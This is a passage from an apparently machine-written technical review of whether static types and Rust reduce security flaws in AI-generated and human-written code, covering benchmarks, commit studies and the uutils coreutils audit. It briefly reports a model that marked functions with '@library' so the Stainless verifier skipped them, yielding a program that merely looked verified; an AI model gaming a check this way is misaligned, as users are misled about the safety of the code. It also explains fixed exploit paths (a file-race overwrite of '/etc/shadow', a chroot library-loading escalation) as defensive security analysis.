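TypePilot's advantage may also come less from types than from its middle step, which reviews the code. The single prompt for safe types gave the model one attempt, while TypePilot gave it a list of mistakes and a chance to fix them. Sternfeld and colleagues found that TypePilot also did better than Self-Planning, in which a model plans the code before writing it, but Self-Planning doesn't include a review of finished code either. A fairer control would keep all three of TypePilot's calls to the model and leave types out of the last prompt. CodeLlama sometimes fixed a problem without using types, which suggests that this control would retain part of the benefit.

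Before building TypePilot, Sternfeld and colleagues tried Stainless, a stricter tool that attempts to prove that a Scala program follows rules stated in its code, such as never accepting a negative number. None of the models could reliably write programs that compiled with Stainless, even for calculating a factorial. They made syntax errors and used ordinary Scala functions that Stainless doesn't support. One factorial program compiled, but the model had marked the main functions with `@library`, which makes Stainless skip them. A user might easily have mistaken it for a verified program.

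### Fix commits in TypeScript and Python

A little evidence comes from everyday work with newer models. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, analysed 56 days of work by one developer, the paper's first author, on a company's AI platform. He used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for the first 28 days, then GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, open models running on the company's own hardware. The table shows the share of commits (saved changes to the code) whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug".

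| | Mostly TypeScript | Mostly Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 46 of 95 (48.4%) |
| GLM | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) |

Peng, Lin and Lee say that neither gap between the languages is statistically significant on its own. They are right about Claude, where a standard chi-square test gives p ≈ 0.44. For GLM, the same test gives p < 0.001, but it assumes that commits are independent. One developer's fix commits come in runs, and the longest run in the GLM period was 58 commits.

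Even a real gap might have little to do with types. The TypeScript code was for the platform's web interface and the Python code for its servers, so the tasks differed. The Python code also had to pass mypy, a static type checker, which makes this a poor comparison of typed with untyped code. TypeScript could also have fewer fix commits because its errors are found sooner, since a type error that the agent corrects before committing its work leaves no fix commit. Type and syntax errors account for only 22 of the 388 fix commits in both periods, and the study doesn't count vulnerabilities.

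### Types and bugs in human code

Researchers have argued for years about whether static types reduce bugs in human-written code. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) reviews their studies. The most concrete result comes from Gao and colleagues (2017), who examined 400 bugs from 398 JavaScript projects on GitHub and found that TypeScript would have prevented 60 of them, or 15%.

That is a worthwhile reduction for an automatic check. It probably understates the total benefit, because it counts only bugs that made it into a project, and a type checker also catches mistakes that a developer would otherwise have found while testing. But the reduction is for bugs of every kind, so the share of vulnerabilities that types would prevent could be higher or lower, depending on how many come from confusing one type of data with another.

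Comparisons of whole projects have been less reliable. Ray and colleagues studied 850 popular GitHub projects in 17 languages and concluded that static typing was better than dynamic typing. Berger and colleagues couldn't reproduce two of the study's four analyses because code was missing and the data were inconsistent. The study had also put some languages in the wrong categories. Of the 41 projects labelled as TypeScript, only 16 contained any, and many dated from before the language's release in 2012. Berger and colleagues concluded that the original finding didn't hold.

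Bogner and Merkel compared 299 JavaScript applications with 305 TypeScript ones. The TypeScript code had fewer signs of poor quality and was easier to understand by their measures. But bug fixes made up 20.6% of its commits, compared with 12.6% for JavaScript, and fixing a bug took about a day longer on average. TypeScript projects that used `any` less often had somewhat better code, but not a lower share of bug fixes.

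TypeScript has a higher share of fix commits than JavaScript here, and a lower share than Python in the work of Peng, Lin and Lee. A high share may mean that a project has more bugs, or that its developers find more of them and describe their commits more carefully. TypeScript projects may also be more complex.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Bogner and Merkel describe one by Kleinschmager and colleagues, in which 36 people did the same kinds of task in Java and in Groovy, a related language that is dynamically typed. Static types saved time on six of nine tasks, including both that involved fixing type errors. They made no difference when people had to fix errors in the program's behavior. An injection flaw in a program that uses plain strings is this kind of error.

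### The missing comparison with JavaScript

TypeScript and JavaScript would make an ideal pair for testing the effect of static types, since they share their libraries and behave the same at run time. Yet there appears to be no study that compares the security of generated code in the two languages on the same tasks. Several recent benchmarks include JavaScript but leave out TypeScript:

- *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 tasks in seven languages.
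- *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) covers 98 vulnerabilities in five.
- *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) uses 1,404 prompts in eight.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues didn't test TypeScript either. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a large study of AI-written commits, combines the two languages in its results. The lack of separate results for TypeScript is surprising, since it became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025.

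The closest evidence comes from Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. In February 2024, they searched GitHub for files with comments crediting an AI tool, and scanned the code below those comments with CodeQL. The table shows the share of files with at least one weakness:

| | TypeScript | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.5% | 8.7% | 16.2% |
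| GitHub Copilot | 7.1% | 9.0% | 18.5% |

CodeQL uses the same queries for TypeScript and JavaScript, so unequal coverage can't explain the gap between them. The ChatGPT files were also similar in length, averaging about 150 lines in TypeScript and 180 in JavaScript. The Copilot figure for TypeScript is nearly useless, because CodeQL found syntax errors in 41 of the 69 files and vulnerabilities in two of the other 28.

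In the ChatGPT code, vulnerabilities affected 37 of about 1,480 TypeScript files and 174 of about 2,010 JavaScript files, a gap large enough to take seriously. But the files did different jobs. A TypeScript file may define how part of a page looks, while a JavaScript file may be a small server that handles passwords. People who choose TypeScript may also be more experienced, or more careful about which suggestions they accept. The models that generated the code are also more than two years old.

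A direct test would take fairly little effort, because CWEval's exploit tests for JavaScript would also work for TypeScript. Researchers would only need to add types to the function signatures, once with plain strings and once with types such as `SafeHtml`. The second version would matter more, since the type checker can't distinguish safe text from unsafe text when both are plain strings.

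## Flaws the compiler cannot see, and whether mistakes move there

No type checker or borrow checker detects a missing permission check, or an injection flaw in a program that uses plain strings. One objection to stricter languages is that they only move a model's mistakes into flaws of this kind. The objection can mean two things, and only one of them would be a reason to doubt that switching to a stricter language helps.

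### A larger share without more flaws

In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 programs in C and 1,000 in Rust for the same tasks, and every vulnerable program has exactly one flaw. The last column shows a different possible outcome for Rust.

| | C | Rust | Rust, with displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a memory flaw | 120 | 5 | 5 |
| Programs with a logic flaw | 180 | 180 | 230 |
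| Vulnerable programs | 300 | 185 | 235 |
| Logic flaws as a share of all flaws | 60% | 97% | 98% |

In the middle column, the model makes exactly as many logic mistakes in Rust as in C, but the share of logic flaws rises from 60% to 97% only because other flaws have disappeared. This is a composition effect. Displacement means that the model makes more logic mistakes when it uses a stricter language for the same tasks, here 230 instead of 180. Even then, Rust has fewer vulnerable programs than C. Displacement would have to add 115 logic flaws to cancel out the benefit.

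The shares in the two Rust columns are almost identical, so a finding that nearly all flaws in Rust code are logic flaws doesn't show whether displacement occurred. Google's Android figures have the same limitation. The share of flaws other than memory errors rose from 24% to more than 80%, but a 92% fall in memory errors would produce that change even if the number of other flaws stayed constant. The shares alone don't show whether that number changed.

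Logic flaws are harder to count than memory errors. When Anthropic had Claude search open-source code for vulnerabilities, it concentrated on memory corruption because crashes and tools like AddressSanitizer make those errors easy to confirm. A program with a logic flaw keeps working. Auditors may therefore spend most of their time on memory errors in a C program and turn to the logic in a Rust one. If each program contains 180 logic flaws, but auditors find 60 in the C program and 120 in the Rust one, the Rust program will appear to have twice as many logic flaws when it has the same number.

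Tests that stop at the first successful attack have a similar problem. They may record only the memory flaw in a C program that also has a logic flaw, then record the logic flaw in its Rust version. Properly testing whether mistakes move to other kinds of flaws requires using the same tasks and attacks in both languages and recording every flaw in each program.

### How a compiler error could lead to a logic flaw

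It isn't hard to construct a case of displacement. In this invented example, a web application in Rust keeps the sessions of logged-in users in a map, and an administrator ends one of them:

```rust
let session = sessions.get_mut(&id).unwrap();
let admin = &sessions[&admin_id];             // rejected
session.active = false;
session.closed_by = admin.name.clone();
```

The compiler rejects this because `session` can modify the map's contents while `admin` is reading from the same map. The right repair is to copy the administrator's name before getting the session. A model might copy the session instead:

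```rust
let mut session = sessions[&id].clone();      // a copy
let admin = &sessions[&admin_id];
session.active = false;
session.closed_by = admin.name.clone();
record(&session);
```

This compiles, and the program logs that the session has ended. But it has changed only the copy, so the session in the map is still active and the user stays logged in. The attempt to satisfy the borrow checker introduced this security flaw. The equivalent C program would have changed the original through a pointer and logged the user out. A test that tried to load a page after the logout would catch the flaw.

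Nobody appears to have counted how often models make this kind of repair. The port of Bun gives a rough idea of how many bugs translating code adds and removes. It had 19 regressions, while 128 old bugs disappeared, but neither number is a count of vulnerabilities.

CWEval's results are evidence against the idea that memory-safe languages in general shift models' mistakes into logic. If they did, models should make fewer non-memory mistakes in C than in Go, JavaScript or Python. Instead, most models did worst in C, even with its memory tasks excluded. Rust still needs a separate test, because its code must satisfy a borrow checker, while Go, JavaScript and Python use garbage collectors.

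### Web backends in six languages

The closest thing to such a test is *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Lunghi and colleagues used for their web servers. It has 28 scenarios for backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Each scenario specifies which requests the application must accept and how it should handle them. The model implements every scenario in 14 web frameworks across Python, JavaScript, Go, PHP, Ruby and Rust, which makes 392 tasks.

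Functional tests and attacks both reach the finished application as network requests, so the same attack can be run against a Rust server and a Python server. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on how well an analyser covers each language.

Vero and colleagues chose backends because they are at the core of most web and cloud software, take more than a single function to write, and are exposed to untrusted users. Backends also suit a test of displacement. All six languages are memory safe, and the attacks target weaknesses such as cross-site scripting, path traversal and poorly protected passwords. Rust's borrow checker can therefore prevent almost no memory flaws that the other languages would allow, which leaves little room for a composition effect. If satisfying Rust's compiler leads models into logic flaws, the Rust programs should be more vulnerable than the Python ones.

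OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original experiment, solved around 60% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded against about half of the average model's working programs. Vero and colleagues chart the results for each framework but don't give exact rates. The charts show that o1 produced fewer working programs in Actix, the only Rust framework, and Lumen, a PHP framework, than in the others, and that those programs were more often vulnerable.

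The Actix result could mean that mistakes move to flaws the compiler cannot see, but it could also reflect the model's lack of familiarity with the framework. o1 had the same trouble with Lumen, a PHP framework, even though PHP has no borrow checker and does most of its type checking at run time. Fewer people use Actix and Lumen than, say, Django or Express, so the model had probably seen less code to learn from. Vero and colleagues found that models generally did worse in less popular frameworks. Because Actix is the only Rust framework in the benchmark, its results can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the framework.

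The rates for individual weaknesses in Actix programs are more informative. These are for prompts that don't mention security:

| Weakness | Rate in Actix |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 100% |
| Poorly protected credentials | 99% |
| Path traversal | 79% |
| SQL injection | 1% |
| Code injection | 0% |

Models almost always made some of these mistakes and almost never made others. Differences in libraries and built-in functions explain this better than the idea that satisfying the compiler makes models careless about everything else, which would predict higher rates across the board. In CWEval, many JavaScript programs calculated a visitor's formula by passing it to `eval`, which is dangerous. Rust has no `eval`, so this flaw is rarer there even though it is unrelated to memory safety. On the other hand, the Rust web framework Actix has no template system of its own, so a model that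 puts a page together with `format!` has to escape the visitor's text itself.

The cross-site scripting rate fits Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that managed web frameworks have stronger built-in application-level defences than Rust. It doesn't confirm that conclusion, since models can also build pages from plain strings in Python or JavaScript. The rates may also be based on a small number of working programs.

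### Newer models on BaxBench

Later results show progress, but they don't compare languages. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, cites a published BaxBench score for Claude Opus 4.5: 56.1% of its programs were both working and secure, or 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses that the attacks would target. Farinha also ran the 28 scenarios again, with one program per scenario. The table shows the results for the benchmark's ordinary prompt:

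| Model and framework | Working | Working and secure | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, FastAPI | 26 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent, FastAPI | 23 of 28 | 16 of 28 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent, Flask | 24 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 25% |

FastAPI and Flask are both Python frameworks. The rates are lower than the half that Vero and colleagues reported for the average model, though their figure covers all 14 frameworks. There appears to be no published BaxBench comparison of Rust with the other languages for a model released in 2026. Such a comparison would be the most useful experiment to run with existing tools.

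Farinha's main experiment tried to prevent these flaws by giving the models security requirements. Software selected the requirements for each task from a manual, without any information about the attacks that would follow. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. This could be chance, because only four of the programs that the tests could compare directly changed from insecure to secure (p = 0.125). The number of programs that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Some of the stricter programs failed functional tests, for example by requiring a password of at least eight characters when the test used `pass1`.

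The effect was clearer on DualGauge, a set of short Python tasks on which a language model judges the test results. The programs passed all nine log injection tests with the requirements and none without them. Log injection is one of the two weaknesses that nearly every CWEval program had, in every language.

Other experiments support this. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, had a separate model name the weaknesses that a task might lead to and added them to the prompt. On a set of risky coding prompts, this produced safe code 91.2% of the time. The rate was only 44.2% when the added weaknesses were chosen at random, and 54.9% when the model instead reviewed and repaired its own draft.

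Models are therefore often able to prevent a logic flaw but don't identify that the task requires it. If that is the usual cause, a stricter compiler would neither add nor remove many logic flaws, because it doesn't supply the missing requirement. In the invented example, the 180 would stay close to 180.

### The audit of uutils

Human-written Rust is another place to look for displacement. The uutils project has rewritten the GNU Coreutils in Rust, mostly by hand. Bedell and colleagues took their seven translation tasks from the original C programs, which also include `cp` for copying files and `chmod` for changing permissions.

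Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, made uutils the default in Ubuntu 25.10 and wanted to keep it in the next long-term release, 26.04. Its own review raised serious concerns, so it hired the security firm Zellic. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Zellic found 113 issues, 73 of them in the most sensitive programs. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 7 of those 73 as critical, 11 as high, 29 as medium and 26 as low severity.

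Of the 113 issues, 44 have a CVE number. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, reprints the description of each one. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Type of flaw | CVEs |
|---|---|
| File races and brief periods with loose permissions | 12 |
| Options, parsing or output that differ from the GNU version | 12 |
| Text that isn't valid UTF-8 | 5 |
| Wrong permissions, ownership or security labels | 5 |
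| Failing to recognise a protected folder | 3 |
| Hidden errors | 3 |
| Mishandled links, without a race | 3 |
| Loading an attacker's library | 1 |

None of them is a memory error, and *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by the Rust consultancy corrode, reaches the same conclusion. Some are hardly vulnerabilities, such as the CVE for a mistake in `tr` about whether a space counts as a visible character. Others could destroy a system. For example, `chmod` refused to change permissions on the whole file system if the user typed `/`, but accepted `/../`, which means the same folder.

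The file races are the most interesting group, because Rust's standard library may have contributed to them. This is essentially what the `install` program did when replacing an existing file:

```rust
fs::remove_file(target)?;
let mut file = File::create(target)?;
io::copy(&mut source, &mut file)?;
```

An attacker who can write to the folder can exploit the gap between the first two lines:

1. An administrator runs `install` with full privileges, and it deletes the old file.
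2. The attacker creates a link with the same name, pointing to `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds the system's password hashes.
3. `File::create` follows the link, empties `/etc/shadow` and opens it for writing.
4. `install` writes the new contents into the password file.

The borrow checker guarantees that nothing changes the text of `target` between these lines. But `target` is only a name that the operating system looks up again on each call, and other programs can change which file it refers to between calls. Rust's rules about data races don't prevent this because they cover only the memory of one program, and the file system is shared between programs.

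Opening the file with the option `create_new(true)` fixes the flaw, because the call then fails if anything with that name exists, including a link. Both versions return the same type, so the type checker accepts either one.

The worst bug in the audit, in corrode's view, involves no race. The `chroot` program makes a chosen folder look like the root of the file system to another program, usually to confine it there. It can also run that program as a less privileged user. uutils did this in the following order:

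```rust
chroot(folder)?;
let user = get_user_by_name(name)?;
setuid(user.uid())?;
exec(command)?;
```

On many Linux systems, looking up a username loads shared libraries, and after the first line runs, the program loads them from inside the new folder. An attacker who can write to that folder can put their own library there. That library runs with full privileges, because the program doesn't give them up until the third line. An attacker who was supposed to be confined to the folder could then take over the machine.

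GNU's version looks up the user before entering the folder, and uutils now does the same. Both orders pass the type checker. A programmer could have made the mistake impossible by making the function that enters the folder require an already looked-up user as an argument, but would first have had to realise that the order matters.

### Did Rust cause these flaws?

The Rust versions have logic flaws, described above, that the GNU programs, written in C, did not have. This meets half of the definition of displacement. The other half is that the stricter language must have caused the flaws, but the Rust code is also new, while the GNU code has had 40 years of corrections. In a Hacker News discussion of the audit, one commenter blamed a lack of experience with Unix and said that long-time developers of such tools had identified most of the mistakes decades ago. If the same people had written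 a new version in C, it might have had many of the same flaws, plus memory errors.

The C versions still have memory errors despite their age. corrode lists nine bugs that GNU fixed between 2021 and 2026, including buffer overflows in `pwd`, `unexpand` and `tail`, but gives a CVE number for only one, in `split`. Comparing CVE counts would therefore make the C programs look far safer than the Rust ones, but part of the difference is due to Canonical paying for an audit and publishing the results in detail.

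corrode also wrote that the Rust version had shipped no such bugs over a comparable period. Funk, who is one of the GNU maintainers, disputed this on Hacker News by linking to a memory-safety advisory against uutils. Someone replied that the developers had fixed that bug long before Ubuntu adopted the project. Another commenter pointed out that the advisory dates from 2021, the year of the oldest GNU bug on corrode's list, so a fair comparison has to include both. On that basis the count is nine to one, which still favours Rust. Nor does the audit prove that no memory errors remain, as corrode acknowledges.

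The file races have a more specific connection to Rust. C programs for Unix often work with handles, which refer to an open file or folder itself and not to its name:

```c
int folder = open("/srv/app", O_DIRECTORY);
int file = openat(folder, "config", O_CREAT | O_EXCL | O_WRONLY, 0600);
```

After the first line, an attacker can't redirect the program by replacing `/srv/app` with a link, because `folder` still refers to the original. The second line fails if the file or link already exists, and otherwise sets the file's permissions when creating it. In Rust, the functions a programmer finds first, such as `File::create` and `fs::set_permissions`, take a path and look it up every time. Even corrode, a supporter of Rust, says this makes the races easier to avoid in C in some ways. Funk has also found them far too easy to write in Rust.

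For example, Funk recorded the system calls made by two versions of `mkfifo`, a command that creates a named pipe for passing data between programs. To make a private pipe, the uutils version first created one that every user could read and write, then restricted its permissions in a separate call that used the pipe's name. Between the two calls, an attacker could replace the pipe with a link. The GNU version created the pipe with the right permissions from the start, and its second call does not follow links.

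Mistakes can move this way, since a programmer who switches from C to Rust loses a habit that prevented a security flaw. But the cause is the design of the standard library, not the borrow checker, and other commenters noted that Go and nearly every other language have the same design. A project can also add its own safer functions. uutils already had a module that works with handles, but it protected only Linux, and one of the 44 CVEs is for leaving macOS and FreeBSD exposed.

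Rust's text type is another plausible cause. A `String` has to contain valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, while file names and environment variables on Unix can contain almost any bytes. C treats all of these as bytes. A Rust program that converts them to a `String` has to replace the invalid bytes, skip the item or stop with an error, and uutils did each of these in at least one place. For example, its `printenv` left out variables with invalid bytes, so an attacker could hide a malicious setting from an administrator looking for one. Rust has types for raw system text that avoid the problem, but `String` is the familiar choice.

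Together, the races and the text errors make up 17 of the 44 CVEs. The other 27 have no obvious connection to Rust, and a rewrite in any language could have produced them. Even 17 is probably too high an estimate of displacement, because new C code would have some file races too.

Most of the flaws were short-lived. Ubuntu 26.04 kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of the races. Holwerda (2026) reports in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* that the next release switched to the Rust versions after uutils had fixed the races. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35354* (2026) lists one of the `mv` races as fixed in the uutils packages for both releases. Fixes took longer to reach some users, and in May Funk still found three of the bugs in a fully updated copy of Ubuntu 26.04.

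uutils now runs GNU's own test suite, which catches many differences in behaviour before they become vulnerabilities. OpenNET's *Выпуск uutils 0.13, варианта GNU Coreutils на языке Rust. Уязвимость в uutils* (2026), a Russian news report from November, says that the latest version passes 684 of these tests and fails 23. The same report announces another vulnerability in uutils, so the list of flaws is still growing.

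### When a crash is the vulnerability

One of the 44 CVEs is for a panic in the uutils version of `sort`. The program can read a list of file names, and it stopped as soon as it reached a name that wasn't valid UTF-8. An attacker who can create a file with such a name could halt a nightly job that sorts the files. This is denial of service, which stops other people from using the program but doesn't let the attacker read or change anything.

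Panics also limit the damage from mistakes that would be much worse in C. In this invented function, the first byte of a network packet gives the length of the message that follows:

```rust
fn message(packet: &[u8]) -> &[u8] {
    let length = packet[0] as usize;
    &packet[1..1 + length]
}
```

An attacker sends a packet with a ten-byte message but gives its length as 200 bytes. A C program that copies 200 bytes into its reply would also send 190 bytes of whatever comes next in memory, perhaps including a password. The Rust program checks the range, finds that it goes past the end of the packet, and panics.

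The program can also avoid the panic by using `packet.get(1..1 + length)`, which returns an empty result when the range is too long, so the program can reject the packet and continue. Clippy, a tool that comes with Rust, can warn about direct indexing, calls that panic on an error, and arithmetic that may overflow. These warnings are off by default, but corrode recommends switching them on for code that handles untrusted input. A coding agent could treat them like compiler errors and fix the code.

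How serious a panic is depends on the program. A web server may lose only the request that caused it, while a backup script may stop halfway without anyone noticing. If a packet can trigger the panic, an attacker can send it again after every restart.

Panics complicate the comparison between C and Rust. Suppose that, in the invented example at the start of this section, 60 of the 120 memory flaws become panics that an attacker can trigger. A test that counts crashes as successful attacks would find 245 vulnerable Rust programs instead of 185, which is still fewer than the 300 in C. The extra 60 are the same memory mistakes with a milder outcome, so a study that grouped them with logic mistakes such as missing permission checks would wrongly report displacement.

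The `sort` bug is different because the C version handles the file name correctly. The stricter text type and a careless conversion introduced the crash.

*rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) describes an AI-assisted audit of open-source Rust projects that found many flaws of both sorts. It also found truncated numbers reaching unsafe blocks. By August 2026, the audit had confirmed 63 findings with working attacks, and maintainers had resolved 33 of the reported problems. Some findings involve inputs that make an algorithm take extremely long. Two are in code that the Chromium browser uses to process images, and three are in software that arranges text on the screen.

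Several of the affected packages are two or three dependency layers below the application that uses them, so a panic in a small image decoder can crash a large program whose own code never panics. A fix reaches users only after each package in between has adopted it.

The search confirms that safe Rust code can still have plenty of flaws an attacker could exploit, but it can't show whether mistakes move to flaws the compiler cannot see. It covered no comparable C projects, and Sergei G doesn't give the number of findings of each type. Requiring a working attack excludes false alarms, but it probably favours crashes over logic flaws, because a crash is easy to demonstrate, while a logic flaw counts only after somebody decides what the correct behaviour would have been.

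### Whether people review less when code compiles

Displacement could also come from reviewers. A reviewer who knows that Rust's compiler is strict may read a program less carefully once it compiles, and overlook a missing permission check that they would have caught in C. It is equally plausible that reviewers would catch more of these flaws in Rust, because not having to trace every pointer leaves them more time to check permissions.

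Nobody appears to have measured either effect. There are studies of how people review generated code, but none of the evidence in the earlier sections compares reviewers of the same program written in a strict language and in a lenient one.

The known cases are mixed. Canonical paid for two rounds of auditing of its Rust rewrite and held back three programs because of what the auditors found. Still, one Hacker News commenter who supports Rust accused the company of treating the language as a reason to rush out a complete rewrite, and argued that Rust is more secure only if everything else is equal. Review of the Bun port also continued after the code compiled, and caught a use-after-free.

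Coding agents could have a similar problem. An agent that stops when the compiler and tests report no errors can miss a missing permission check, because it produces no error. In Rust, the agent may also use more of its attempts fixing ownership errors first. But the absence of errors is just as misleading in Python, where even less has been checked when the program first runs.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would plant the same logic flaws in C and Rust versions of a program, randomly assign each reviewer to one version, give everyone equal time, and count the flaws they find. Telling half of the reviewers that the code compiled without warnings would show whether that information alone makes them less careful. The same experiment could be run much more cheaply on models that review code.
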